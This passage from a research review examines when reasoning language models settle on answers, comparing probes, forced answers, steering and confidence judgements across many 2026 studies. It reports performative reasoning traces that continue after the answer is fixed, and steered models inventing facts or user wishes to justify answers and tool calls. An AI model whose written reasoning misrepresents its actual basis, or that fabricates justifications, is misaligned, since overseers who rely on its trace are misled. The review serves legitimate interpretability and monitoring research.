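They measured how fast each method's accuracy rose through the trace and subtracted the monitor's rate from the probe's. A value near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged somewhat behind the probe even on hard questions. Letting the monitor reply "N/A" probably lowered its early scores, but this option applied to both sets of questions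 and can't explain the contrast between them.

When DeepSeek-R1 answered an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of the final answer as soon as the prompt ended. Yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times. On another question, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different option. A probe can therefore be highly confident before the answer has settled. Han and colleagues also object that a probe may detect only the answer the model is about to mention.

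The result also depends heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe that read one token at a time identified the final answer with an average accuracy of 31.85% across DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, little better than chance. An attention probe, which classifies a weighted average of the activations of all tokens so far and learns the weighting in training, reached 87.98%. The answer may be readable at only a few positions, such as the end of the list of options, where Wong and colleagues could already identify a model's choice. An attention probe can use those positions from anywhere in the trace, whereas a single-token probe can use only the current one.

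A more flexible probe might also work out the answer itself. To check this, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels, and it performed near chance. This rules out little, because no probe could learn to predict random labels on new questions. The forced answers are better evidence, since they involve no trained probe and were also accurate early on MMLU.

If the later text contributes nothing to an answer, stopping early should barely reduce accuracy. Goodfire, where most of the team works, reports in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. Goodfire adds that "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewards correct answers, so a trace has to be useful to the model but does not have to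 show a reader when the model settled on an answer.

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" are a poor guide to when the model commits to an answer. Boppana and colleagues found that changes of direction were about half as frequent per step in traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, so such phrases do indicate that the model is less certain about the question. But they found no consistent link between an individual phrase and a nearby shift in the probe's confidence. Scalena and colleagues likewise found that sentences began with "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after the commitment boundary.

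### Answers that a model can reach but not yet state

Forcing an answer interrupts any calculation under way, so it may miss an answer that the model is close to reaching. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared forced answers with those the model reached when allowed to continue. They kept the first part of a trace, let the model continue freely eight times, and counted the answer as recoverable if at least six continuations reached the correct answer. With 10% of the trace, Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode passed this test on 70% of MATH-500 problems, but its forced answers were right on only 34%. Wang and Zhu call this difference the detection–extraction gap.

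In one example, the model had to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100. All eight continuations reached the right answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. In another, it had to apply the function 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. The steps give 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the square root is 256. All eight continuations were again right, but the forced answer was 4, a value from partway through the calculation. Rewording the forcing prompt did not eliminate the difference between forced answers and continuations.

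Wang and Zhu relate the gap to how strongly the forcing prompt disturbs the model. If a* is the right answer, then

P(a* | free continuation) − P(a* | forced answer) ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures assign to any set of outcomes. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were 92.4% and 22.0%, so d is at least 0.70. The inequality follows directly from the definition of d. It shows that forcing changes the output a great deal, but it doesn't show that the model had already settled on the answer.

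Wang and Zhu's other results suggest that the model often had not settled on an answer so early in its reasoning. After the first 10% of a trace, Qwen3's free continuations on MATH-500 averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original traces, so the model was doing nearly all the work again. On problems it could solve, continuations from the 10% mark were right 89.0% of the time, while a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right 87.6% of the time. Replacing 30% of the tokens in the opening text with random ones lowered the success rate only from 97.5% to 94.8%. The model may have hardly needed the opening text, which is a simpler explanation than Wang and Zhu's view that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state.

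"Recoverable" may therefore mean only that the model can solve the problem. The gap is still a reason for caution about forced answers, which can make an answer seem to settle later than it does. Free continuations have the opposite bias, because they give the model time to work out an answer it did not yet have. By 70% of the way through the trace, the gap had shrunk to about 5 percentage points.

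### Comparing the trace with the model step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for reasoning steps where the text and the activations didn't match. They tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the running vector by the model's output matrix, to get a probability for the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if this probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

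In 58.0% of the mismatches the researchers recorded, the probability hardly changed from one step to the next. They call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text the model writes after it has settled on an answer. Two experiments suggest that these steps contribute little. Replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

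However, the definition of a confabulated step is broader than the label suggests. It covers any mismatch with a stable probability, including cases where the text has mentioned the answer and the probability stays low. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the internal signal did not run at least two steps ahead of the text, so most are not clear examples of a model that settles early and then fills in the reasoning. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one appears uncommitted.

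### Difficulty, task and model family

Estimates of when the answer settles range from the first eighth of the reasoning trace to its end, partly because studies define settling differently. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) defines it as the last change in the predicted answer. On three very hard sets of questions, including AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after that change. The model can therefore keep reasoning long after its answer settles on hard questions too, even if the answer is not readable at the start.

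*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a model as committed only once every later forced answer is correct. In its arithmetic experiments, this point came near the end of the trace. The models could often give the right answer straight from the prompt, but did worse when forced to answer partway through the working. Under this definition, a single wrong answer moves the point of commitment later, and Wang and Zhu's examples show why a forced answer in the middle of a calculation might be wrong. The finding is still evidence that a model can give the right answer at the start without having settled on it.

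A boundary's position also depends on how much the model writes after it settles. If two models both settle after 600 tokens, but one stops at 1,000 and the other keeps checking until 3,000, their boundaries fall at 60% and 20% of their traces. Gemma's early boundary may therefore mean that it settles sooner than GPT-OSS-20B, that it spends more of its trace on checking, or both.

With those cautions, difficulty explains much of the variation. Wang and Zhu grouped MATH-500 problems by level, which keeps the kind of task roughly constant. For Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode, the answer became recoverable 13% of the way through the trace on the easiest problems and 32% on the hardest. Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the same MMLU questions, attention probes identified the final answer with an average accuracy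 of 55% in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% in the 32-billion-parameter model, and 88% in DeepSeek-R1 itself. The larger models could probably have answered more of the questions before they began to reason.

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond confounds difficulty with the kind of task, since MMLU mostly calls for recall and GPQA-Diamond for several steps of reasoning. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters apart from difficulty. On ProsQA, which requires finding a path through a network of linked facts, models were almost always wrong without reasoning and over 94% accurate with it. Yet the text and the internal signal agreed on only 4% to 37% of steps, so the text can fail to track the model's internal progress even when the task requires reasoning.

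In that study, differences among the four main models were not statistically significant on average, but they were large on particular tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13% for Gemma 3 27B. Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that model family mattered more than difficulty. This may be partly because they excluded questions that a model could answer immediately, where an effect of difficulty would be easiest to see.

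### Settling on an answer and judging that it is right

All these studies are about when a model settles on a particular answer, which is different from when it decides that it knows the answer. Forced answers can't show the difference, because a model that has to answer the Rosenblatt question partway through its reasoning will name someone even if its full trace would have ended with "I don't know".

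A settled answer may also be wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers scored the options at the start of each trace, at every quarter and at the end. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option scored highest at the midpoint and at every later check. In the other two thirds, the model settled on its wrong answer in the second half of the trace, so longer reasoning does not always lead towards the right answer.

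To find out when a model can tell that it will be right, we need a probe that predicts correctness instead of the answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on Qwen3 8B's activations at several points in its reasoning about 1,500 mathematics problems, half of them easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. A model can hardly have solved a competition problem in four tokens, so this signal must come almost entirely from the question. It is more like the forecasts that other probes make at the last prompt token than a judgement about a particular solution.

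Much of that forecast may reflect how difficult the problem is. Qwen3 solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe that could only tell the two groups apart would have an AUROC of about 0.77. But David's probe also predicted success within each group, scoring 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones after four tokens, so it detected more than which group a problem was in. By 32 tokens the scores had risen to 0.84 and 0.76, which suggests that the first lines of reasoning add some information about whether the attempt will succeed.

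The overall scores fell later in the trace. David attributes this to selection, because the model finishes easy problems sooner and leaves mostly hard ones in the sample. Only 566 of the 1,500 traces were still running at 512 tokens, the maximum length David allowed. That limit is far below the 2,881 tokens the same model averaged on MATH-500 in Wang and Zhu's tests. If traces that reached the limit counted as wrong, the probe may have been partly predicting whether the model would finish in time.

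## Does a readable signal show a decision?

Most attempts to date a model's decision rest on one inference. A probe predicts the coming answer from the activations at some point in the text, and the researcher concludes that the model had decided by then. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. The answer is readable at time t, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations there.
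2. The model therefore holds that answer at t.
3. It uses what it holds to produce its response.
4. Nothing it writes after t will change the answer.

Suppose a reasoning model is working on the Rosenblatt question, and a probe outputs "Sugeno" after the model's third sentence. Researchers need only show that the probe beats chance on questions outside its training data to establish that the answer is readable. They also have to rule out other ways for the probe to succeed before they can conclude that the model holds the answer. The model might be about to write Sugeno's name as one candidate among several, or the activations might describe the question in enough detail for the probe to work out the answer on its own. Researchers have to intervene on the signal, for instance by steering, to show that the model uses it.

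The claim about later text is the hardest to make precise. Greedy decoding fixes the whole response in advance, so the claim is meaningful only if it covers text that the model could have written instead. A researcher can sample several continuations from t, or insert a misleading argument, and check whether the answer stays the same. An answer that stays the same across samples may still change when the misleading argument is inserted.

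### Reading the answer or the next name

When a model compares candidates in its trace, the activations just before each candidate's name must hold the information the model needs to write that name. Han and colleagues tested whether a researcher could mistake this information for a decision. Their method, emission-controlled probing, trains two probes of the same design on the same activations. One predicts the candidate that the model will name next, and the other predicts the model's final answer. The test is most informative where the next name is a wrong candidate, because the two targets then differ.

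Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so the wording does not reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its working and solved 98.7% of them. In 353 of the correct responses, it named a wrong candidate before it named the right one. The researchers read its activations in these responses one token before the first wrong name. The next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%.

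The chance levels differ slightly. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is never the right answer here, so a guess at it succeeds 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract the chance levels to get an "emission gap":

gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 0.58. In Qwen, the final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, the probe identified it 18.2% of the time, which is chance level. This rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

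A weak probe might have missed an answer that was there. To check, the researchers added the right candidate's vector to the activations. The probe then found the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Any signal of that form in the unaltered activations was therefore probably weaker than the weakest one they added, though the model could encode its answer in some other form.

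The low score has a simpler explanation. Llama does no better than chance on these puzzles without written working, so while it is still naming wrong candidates, it may not have an answer yet. The experiment therefore shows how the inference can go wrong, because a strong signal can be about a candidate that the model will not choose. Han and colleagues say no one has yet tested whether earlier probes went wrong in this way.

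### What a probe reads when the model is wrong

On MMLU, the same researchers found the opposite order. They had Qwen3-8B reason before answering and used attention probes over the whole trace so far, like the one used to find early answers in DeepSeek-R1. One probe predicted the final answer and the other predicted the next option letter in the text, and they were tested wherever the two differed. The final-answer probe beat a constant guess by 62.8 percentage points, while the next-letter probe beat it by 23.0. Before the trace had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe already beat the constant guess by 40.2 points.

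The sizes of these leads are not strictly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing, which makes the final answer an easier target. The researchers also don't know what reversed the order, since the model, task, text positions and probe all changed together. They tried to vary model and task separately, but the next-name probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. As they point out, a probe that fails to train is no evidence that the information is missing. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B, the model behind the 96.6% figure, also gave stronger final-answer readings on MMLU at the one layer where all its probes trained properly, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

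On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe gave the model's own letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%. A probe that was solving the questions independently would have given the correct letter more often than the model's. This is much better evidence that the probe reads something about the model's choice than a control with random labels would be.

The same check gave the opposite result in a different model. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong responses, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7%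 of the time and the option the model chose 17.4% of the time. When the model's answer to a question varied between attempts, the probe matched the answer from the attempt it was given only 54% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

The model was right on nearly 88% of the answers that Kirin could score, so a probe trained to predict its choices can do well by learning which option is correct. By token 48, the activations contained information about the correct option, but the model often went on to write something else. Someone who saw only the probe's overall accuracy could easily have concluded that the model had already chosen by then.

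Kirin's main probe, which reads the model's activations, predicted whether the coming answer would be right, using responses that had not stated an answer within those 48 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read only the visible text, did about as well, at 0.770. But the model often keeps writing after it has answered and may then give a different option. The original labels used the last option, so Kirin relabelled each response by the first answer it gave as final, which changed 77 of 1,745 labels. The probe's AUROC then rose slightly, to 0.777, while DeBERTa's fell to 0.523.

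The relabelled test set contained only 29 wrong answers, too few to conclude that the activations predict the model's first commitment and the text does not. In a second set of 1,164 questions, all labelled by the first answer, the text reader scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683. The more modest lesson is that a score for predicting "the answer" can depend heavily on which of several answers the researcher counts.

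The second set also addresses the objection that such probes detect only difficulty. Simple facts about the question, together with token probabilities, predicted success as well as the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.681. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong response to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of the 73 pairs. The question's difficulty is the same for both responses, so the probe must detect something about the attempt. The signal was strongest where the wrong response reached its answer sooner, so the probe may partly be detecting how soon a response reaches its answer.

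### From reading to intervening

Steering along a probe's direction failed in both of these studies. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently changed how often the model was right. This is a demanding test, because a direction can indicate that the model is likely to be right without supplying the facts or reasoning steps it needs.

Han and colleagues tried something easier, which was to change the answer to a different candidate. They first checked their method at the point where the model writes its answer. It should have worked there, but it changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from it.

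They then ran an exploratory test, replacing the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The next name changed to match in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. This suggests that the signal for the next name has almost no influence on the final answer, although the researchers had not specified beforehand how small an effect would count as none. The change in the next name is also unsurprising, since those activations must contain the name for the model to write it.

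### The four-phase abstention experiment

The best evidence that a model acts on an internal signal concerns abstention, not the choice of a particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues put 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. (They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.) The experiment had four phases:

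| Phase | What the model could do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | Measure confidence before abstention is possible |
| 2 | Choose an answer or abstain | See whether that confidence predicts abstention |
| 3 | The same, while researchers steer Gemma | Test whether changing the signal changes the choice |
| 4 | The same, with a stated confidence threshold | Test whether instructions change the rule |

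A signal measured while a model is choosing whether to abstain might simply reflect that choice, which is a problem for most probes. The first phase avoids this by measuring confidence when the model has to pick an answer.

For the second phase, the researchers fitted a threshold model, in which the chance of abstaining depends on earlier confidence C and on D, the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right:

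P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · C + β_D · D)

As before, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o, with confidence as the only predictor, β₀ was 2.75 and β_C was −4.87. At a confidence of 0.3, the chance of abstaining is σ(1.29), or 78%. At 0.8, it is σ(−1.15), or 24%. GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, which happens at a confidence of 2.75/4.87, or 0.56. Kumaran and colleagues report an indifference point of about 0.77, from a version that includes difficulty. Adding difficulty improved the fit only a little, so it is unclear why the two figures are so far apart.

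With all predictors in the statistical model, confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty, question wording or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Confidence was the best predictor the researchers tried, but it was incomplete, scoring 0.106 on its own on a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess and 1 is perfect.

In the third phase, they built a steering vector from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, half with a large margin between its best option and abstaining, and half with a small one. They added the vector at the last prompt token, scaled to at most 6% of the running vector's usual length. As described earlier, this could greatly raise or lower abstention. The effect peaked at layer 31, about halfway through the network. Such small additions could hardly have so large an effect unless the model's choice were sensitive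 to the direction. But the margin used to build the vector includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction may represent the choice itself as well as the confidence behind it.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to separate these possibilities. It splits the effect of steering on abstention into routes, each passing through an intermediate quantity. The size of a route is the product of two regression slopes, one for how much steering changes the intermediate quantity and one for how much that quantity changes abstention. The first route was the shift in probability from abstaining to the best real option. Its product was −0.55, equal to 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The second was a change in the rule that turns a given confidence into abstention, with a product of −0.22, or 26%. A direct effect of −0.32 remained. The three effects add up to more than the total because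 the logistic curve is not a straight line, so the percentages can't be read as shares of the total.

The 67% figure can't show that confidence is a separate state from which the choice follows. Gemma outputs whichever of the five options has the highest probability, and the researchers calculated the "confidence shift" from those same probabilities, so anything that turns an abstention into an answer has to shift them. The first two phases provide better evidence, because the researchers measured confidence when the model had no option to abstain, and it still predicted abstention.

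In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The threshold and the model's earlier confidence had effects of similar size. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with C now in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T₅₀ equal to C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when told to answer if more than 46% sure. Gemma almost ignored the original wording until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. The same confidence can therefore lead to an answer or an abstention depending on the prompt. Someone who has read a model's confidence has not yet read its decision.

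### Why stated confidence does not respond to the same push

These results seem to conflict with the verbal-confidence study by Kumaran and colleagues, in which steering Gemma at the colon just before its answer did not change its stated confidence.

But the two experiments measure different outputs. Gemma computes its choice between answering and abstaining at the colon, so an intervention there directly affects that choice. It rates a finished answer much later, using mainly information from the answer and the line break.

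The abstention result is also weaker evidence about timing than "steering before the answer" suggests. The answers were one token long, so the steering acts on the middle layers of the same computation that produces the answer. The result is therefore consistent with the verdict coming either before the first word or with the answer. The multiple-choice format also makes an early verdict easier, because the prompt supplies the candidate answers. When Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma at the end of the question, before the list of options, they found almost no information about its later confidence.

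To separate the two views, researchers need responses in which the model writes something else first.

### Steering answers and actions before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence about the Second World War contains an anachronism. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote out its reasoning, predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social judgements, and 0.808 to 0.961 for statements about sports. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUROC was 0.688 to 0.878.

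They then steered the models towards the opposite answer. In every combination of model and task, steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than an equally large push at right angles to it. Some models invented support for the new answer. One stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then judged a sentence about him plausible. Others reasoned correctly but drew the opposite conclusion. For example, one stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

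Cox and colleagues argue that such cases show an answer acting independently of the written reasoning. They acknowledge a more ordinary explanation. They added the vector at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so it could have changed the answer directly. The written reasoning was also often unsound. In a random sample of 200 responses with changed answers, an AI judge found that 108 contained false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

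Their experiments without steering say more about whether an early answer is settled. They took correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the models seldom needed the reasoning they had written. Then they replaced it with reasoning that implied the wrong answer. On anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect, 52% to 78% of the answers changed. An answer can thus be readable before the reasoning, and the model can reach it without the reasoning, yet contrary text can still overturn it. (A model would seldom write such misleading text itself, so these figures don't show how often early answers change in normal use.)

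In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a choice closer to abstention. Two reasoning models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one, sometimes because no available tool could do the job. Before the reasoning began, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The table shows how often steering at the strongest setting reversed the choice. Each figure is based on 100 test cases.

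| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. Vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none of the choices, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. When a user asked Qwen3 to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered model replied that it could not play music. The steered model set the volume to 100. On When2Call, two AI judges agreed on how the reasoning had changed in 58 of the induced calls. In 53 of those, they found that the model had justified the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes.

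These results show that the direction influences the action, but not that the action was settled before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the vector from activations before the first word, but they applied it throughout the prompt and the response, so it could have slightly influenced each sentence of the reasoning. Their own comparison supports this explanation. With reasoning switched off, the same intervention changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3's choices, and in every condition it changed fewer than with reasoning on. If the choice had been complete at the start, hundreds of extra tokens should not have made it easier to reverse.

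The unsteered traces also suggest that some choices change during the reasoning. The probe's AUROC dropped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and recovered to nearly 1 by the end. Its predictions before the reasoning and at the end agreed over 80% of the time, and noise in the early probe may explain part of the remaining disagreement.

Reasoning models may also depend less on the early signal. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering changed almost no answers. Neither study ran the cleaner test of steering only at the last prompt token and checking whether the final answer still changes.

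### The case against a single moment

Much of this evidence gives some reason to doubt that there is a single moment of decision. Steering Gemma at one position changes whether it chooses to answer but not its stated confidence. There is also more than one signal. In the abstention experiment, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its answer was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the other. If a choice depends on several signals that become available at different points, there may be no single point at which the model decides.

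GPT-4o's chance of abstaining falls smoothly as its confidence rises, but this doesn't show that any single choice was gradual. The curve showing this combines results from 1,000 questions, and a model with a sharp cut-off that shifted from question to question would produce the same smooth curve. In reasoning traces, confidence in a forced answer often jumps at one sentence, which suggests that answers don't always settle gradually.

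The defensible version of the view is that we can say when a model decided only for a particular output and a particular kind of disturbance. Suppose a model answers the Rosenblatt question with a bare name. Until the last layer at the colon, a disturbance could still turn "Mich" into the start of "I don't know". After that, the first token is fixed, but the model's confidence in the name can still change at the line break. If the model reasons first, there is more than one correct answer to when it decided. It may have favoured Sugeno from the start and would have named him without any reasoning, yet a false sentence halfway through could have led it to Tanaka.

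## Are early judgements as accurate as late ones?

A model can judge its chance of being right on the Rosenblatt question either at the colon, before it writes a name, or at the line break, after it writes one. The later judgement should be more accurate because it can draw on more information. The size of the difference matters because a model that abstains at the colon avoids generating an answer but may withhold a name that would have been right.

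### Two probabilities

Before answering, a model can at best estimate p(x), its chance of answering question x correctly. Afterwards it can estimate q(x, y), the chance that a particular answer y is right. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) estimates p, and their P(True) estimates q. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for reasoning models, where the evidence for q includes the reasoning trace. A given name either is or isn't the 2010 winner, so a q of 0.9 means that 90% of answers are right among those that look equally good to a judge with limited evidence.

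If a model samples its answers, p is the average of q over the answers it might give, weighted by how often it gives them:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · q(x, y)

This means that an ideal late judge never does worse on average than an ideal early one. Suppose the penalty for a stated confidence c is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. For an answer with chance q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (c − q)², which is lowest when c equals q. The late judge can choose c separately for each answer. The early judge has to choose one c for all of them, and the best choice is p, with an expected penalty of

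p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The late judge's penalty is the average of q(1 − q). The early judge's penalty is larger by the variance of q, which can't be negative, so waiting never makes the expected penalty worse. If half of a model's drafts have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1, then p is 0.5, the early penalty is 0.25 and the late penalty is 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is the variance. If every draft had q = 0.5, both penalties would be 0.25 and waiting wouldn't lower the penalty.

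A late judgement can use the results of computation that the model had not yet done when it finished reading the prompt. Under greedy decoding, these results are not new information in the strict sense, because the question already determines the answer.

A problem from Finlay and colleagues shows how judging late can help. One person has flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have had it. The task is to find how many people each person infects per round, and the correct answer is 13. A model with 7 billion parameters began with a confidence of 0.80. It then set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, although the answer had to be a whole number. It guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.30. The model could not have foreseen this error from the question alone.

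### Asking before and after

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compares the two judgements in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Each model first received a question, with an instruction not to solve it, and estimated its chance of success as a percentage. It then answered the question, received its own answer back, and gave a second percentage. Kale calls the first percentage a "feeling of knowing", a term from research on human memory. The table gives the AUROCs before and after answering, which measure how well each percentage separated right answers from wrong ones.

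| Model | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Five open models (range) | 0.56–0.67 → 0.60–0.71 | 0.52–0.59 → 0.55–0.63 | 0.51–0.66 → 0.53–0.69 |

Post-answer confidence did better than pre-answer confidence in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and domain, but usually by only a few hundredths. Kale reports that the largest gains came in mathematics, where a model has the most work to do between the two judgements. That result depends almost entirely on Claude, which gained 0.29 in mathematics, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.03. The open models gained about 0.03 on average in mathematics and 0.05 in factual recall. On logic, Claude's judgement got worse after it had answered.

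*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), a later study of confidence in English and Marathi, gives the Claude result in more detail. On mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791, with margins of error of about 0.09. This is not a replication, since both commercial models' results on factual recall and mathematics match those in the earlier paper to two decimal places, even though the two papers name different mathematics datasets. The papers also report opposite changes in Claude's calibration on logic after it answers. Its ECE falls from 0.34 to 0.27 in the earlier paper and rises from 0.341 to 0.472 in the later one.

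Another reason for caution is that the multilingual study capped responses at 450 tokens, which may have cut some mathematical solutions short. A model that is given its own unfinished solution can mark it down without checking the mathematics, while its early judgement can't account for the cut-off.

Waiting until after the answer to judge confidence helped little with the errors that matter most for honesty. Kale sorted 200 wrong responses by cause, and those with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 0.837 before the answer and 0.758 after it. On 201 questions about local events in Marathi-speaking parts of India, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.558 before answering to 0.616 after, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.521 to 0.579. Translating the standard English questions into Marathi changed calibration much less, so the main problem seems to be missing knowledge rather than the language.

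### Better instruments and longer waits

A model's activations may contain more information about whether it is right than its stated confidence does, both before and after it answers. Kale also trained linear probes on the five open models' activations at the end of each confidence request. The best probes beat stated confidence at both times. For factual recall, their AUROC was about 0.1 higher both before and after the answer. For logic, the advantage grew from 0.09 before the answer to 0.15 after it, and for mathematics it grew from 0.05 to 0.07.

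The early probes averaged 0.70 on factual recall and 0.63 on both logic and mathematics. The same models' stated confidence after answering averaged about 0.66, 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. Using a probe instead of stated confidence therefore improved the judgement slightly more than waiting until after the answer did. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on about a thousand marked answers to similar questions, while the models rated their own confidence without such training.

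In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and delay. They saved Qwen3 8B's activations and the grades for its answers while it was learning mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used this data to train a small separate network to estimate the chance that an answer was right. One version used only the activations from the end of the prompt, and another used those from the finished response.

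| Measure | Before the response | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, mathematics | 0.785 | 0.884 |
| AUROC, factual questions | 0.650 | 0.725 |
| ECE, mathematics | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| ECE, factual questions | 0.268 | 0.104 |
| Average time to get an estimate, mathematics | 25–44 milliseconds | 58–230 seconds |

The late version was better throughout, but the extra evidence may not explain the whole difference. Ni and colleagues point out that the two versions also had different training targets and got their activations in different ways. Both versions had trained only on mathematics, so the factual results reflect transfer as well as timing. The early version's calibration worsened much more with the change of subject.

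The delay figures come from eight questions per dataset, run one at a time with slow software. When the same kind of processor handled many questions together, it averaged 0.372 seconds per question on one of these datasets. Even so, the early estimate is available almost immediately. Kale measures computation instead of time and finds that a late judgement takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much as an early one. If the system is going to produce an answer anyway, most of that computation would happen regardless.

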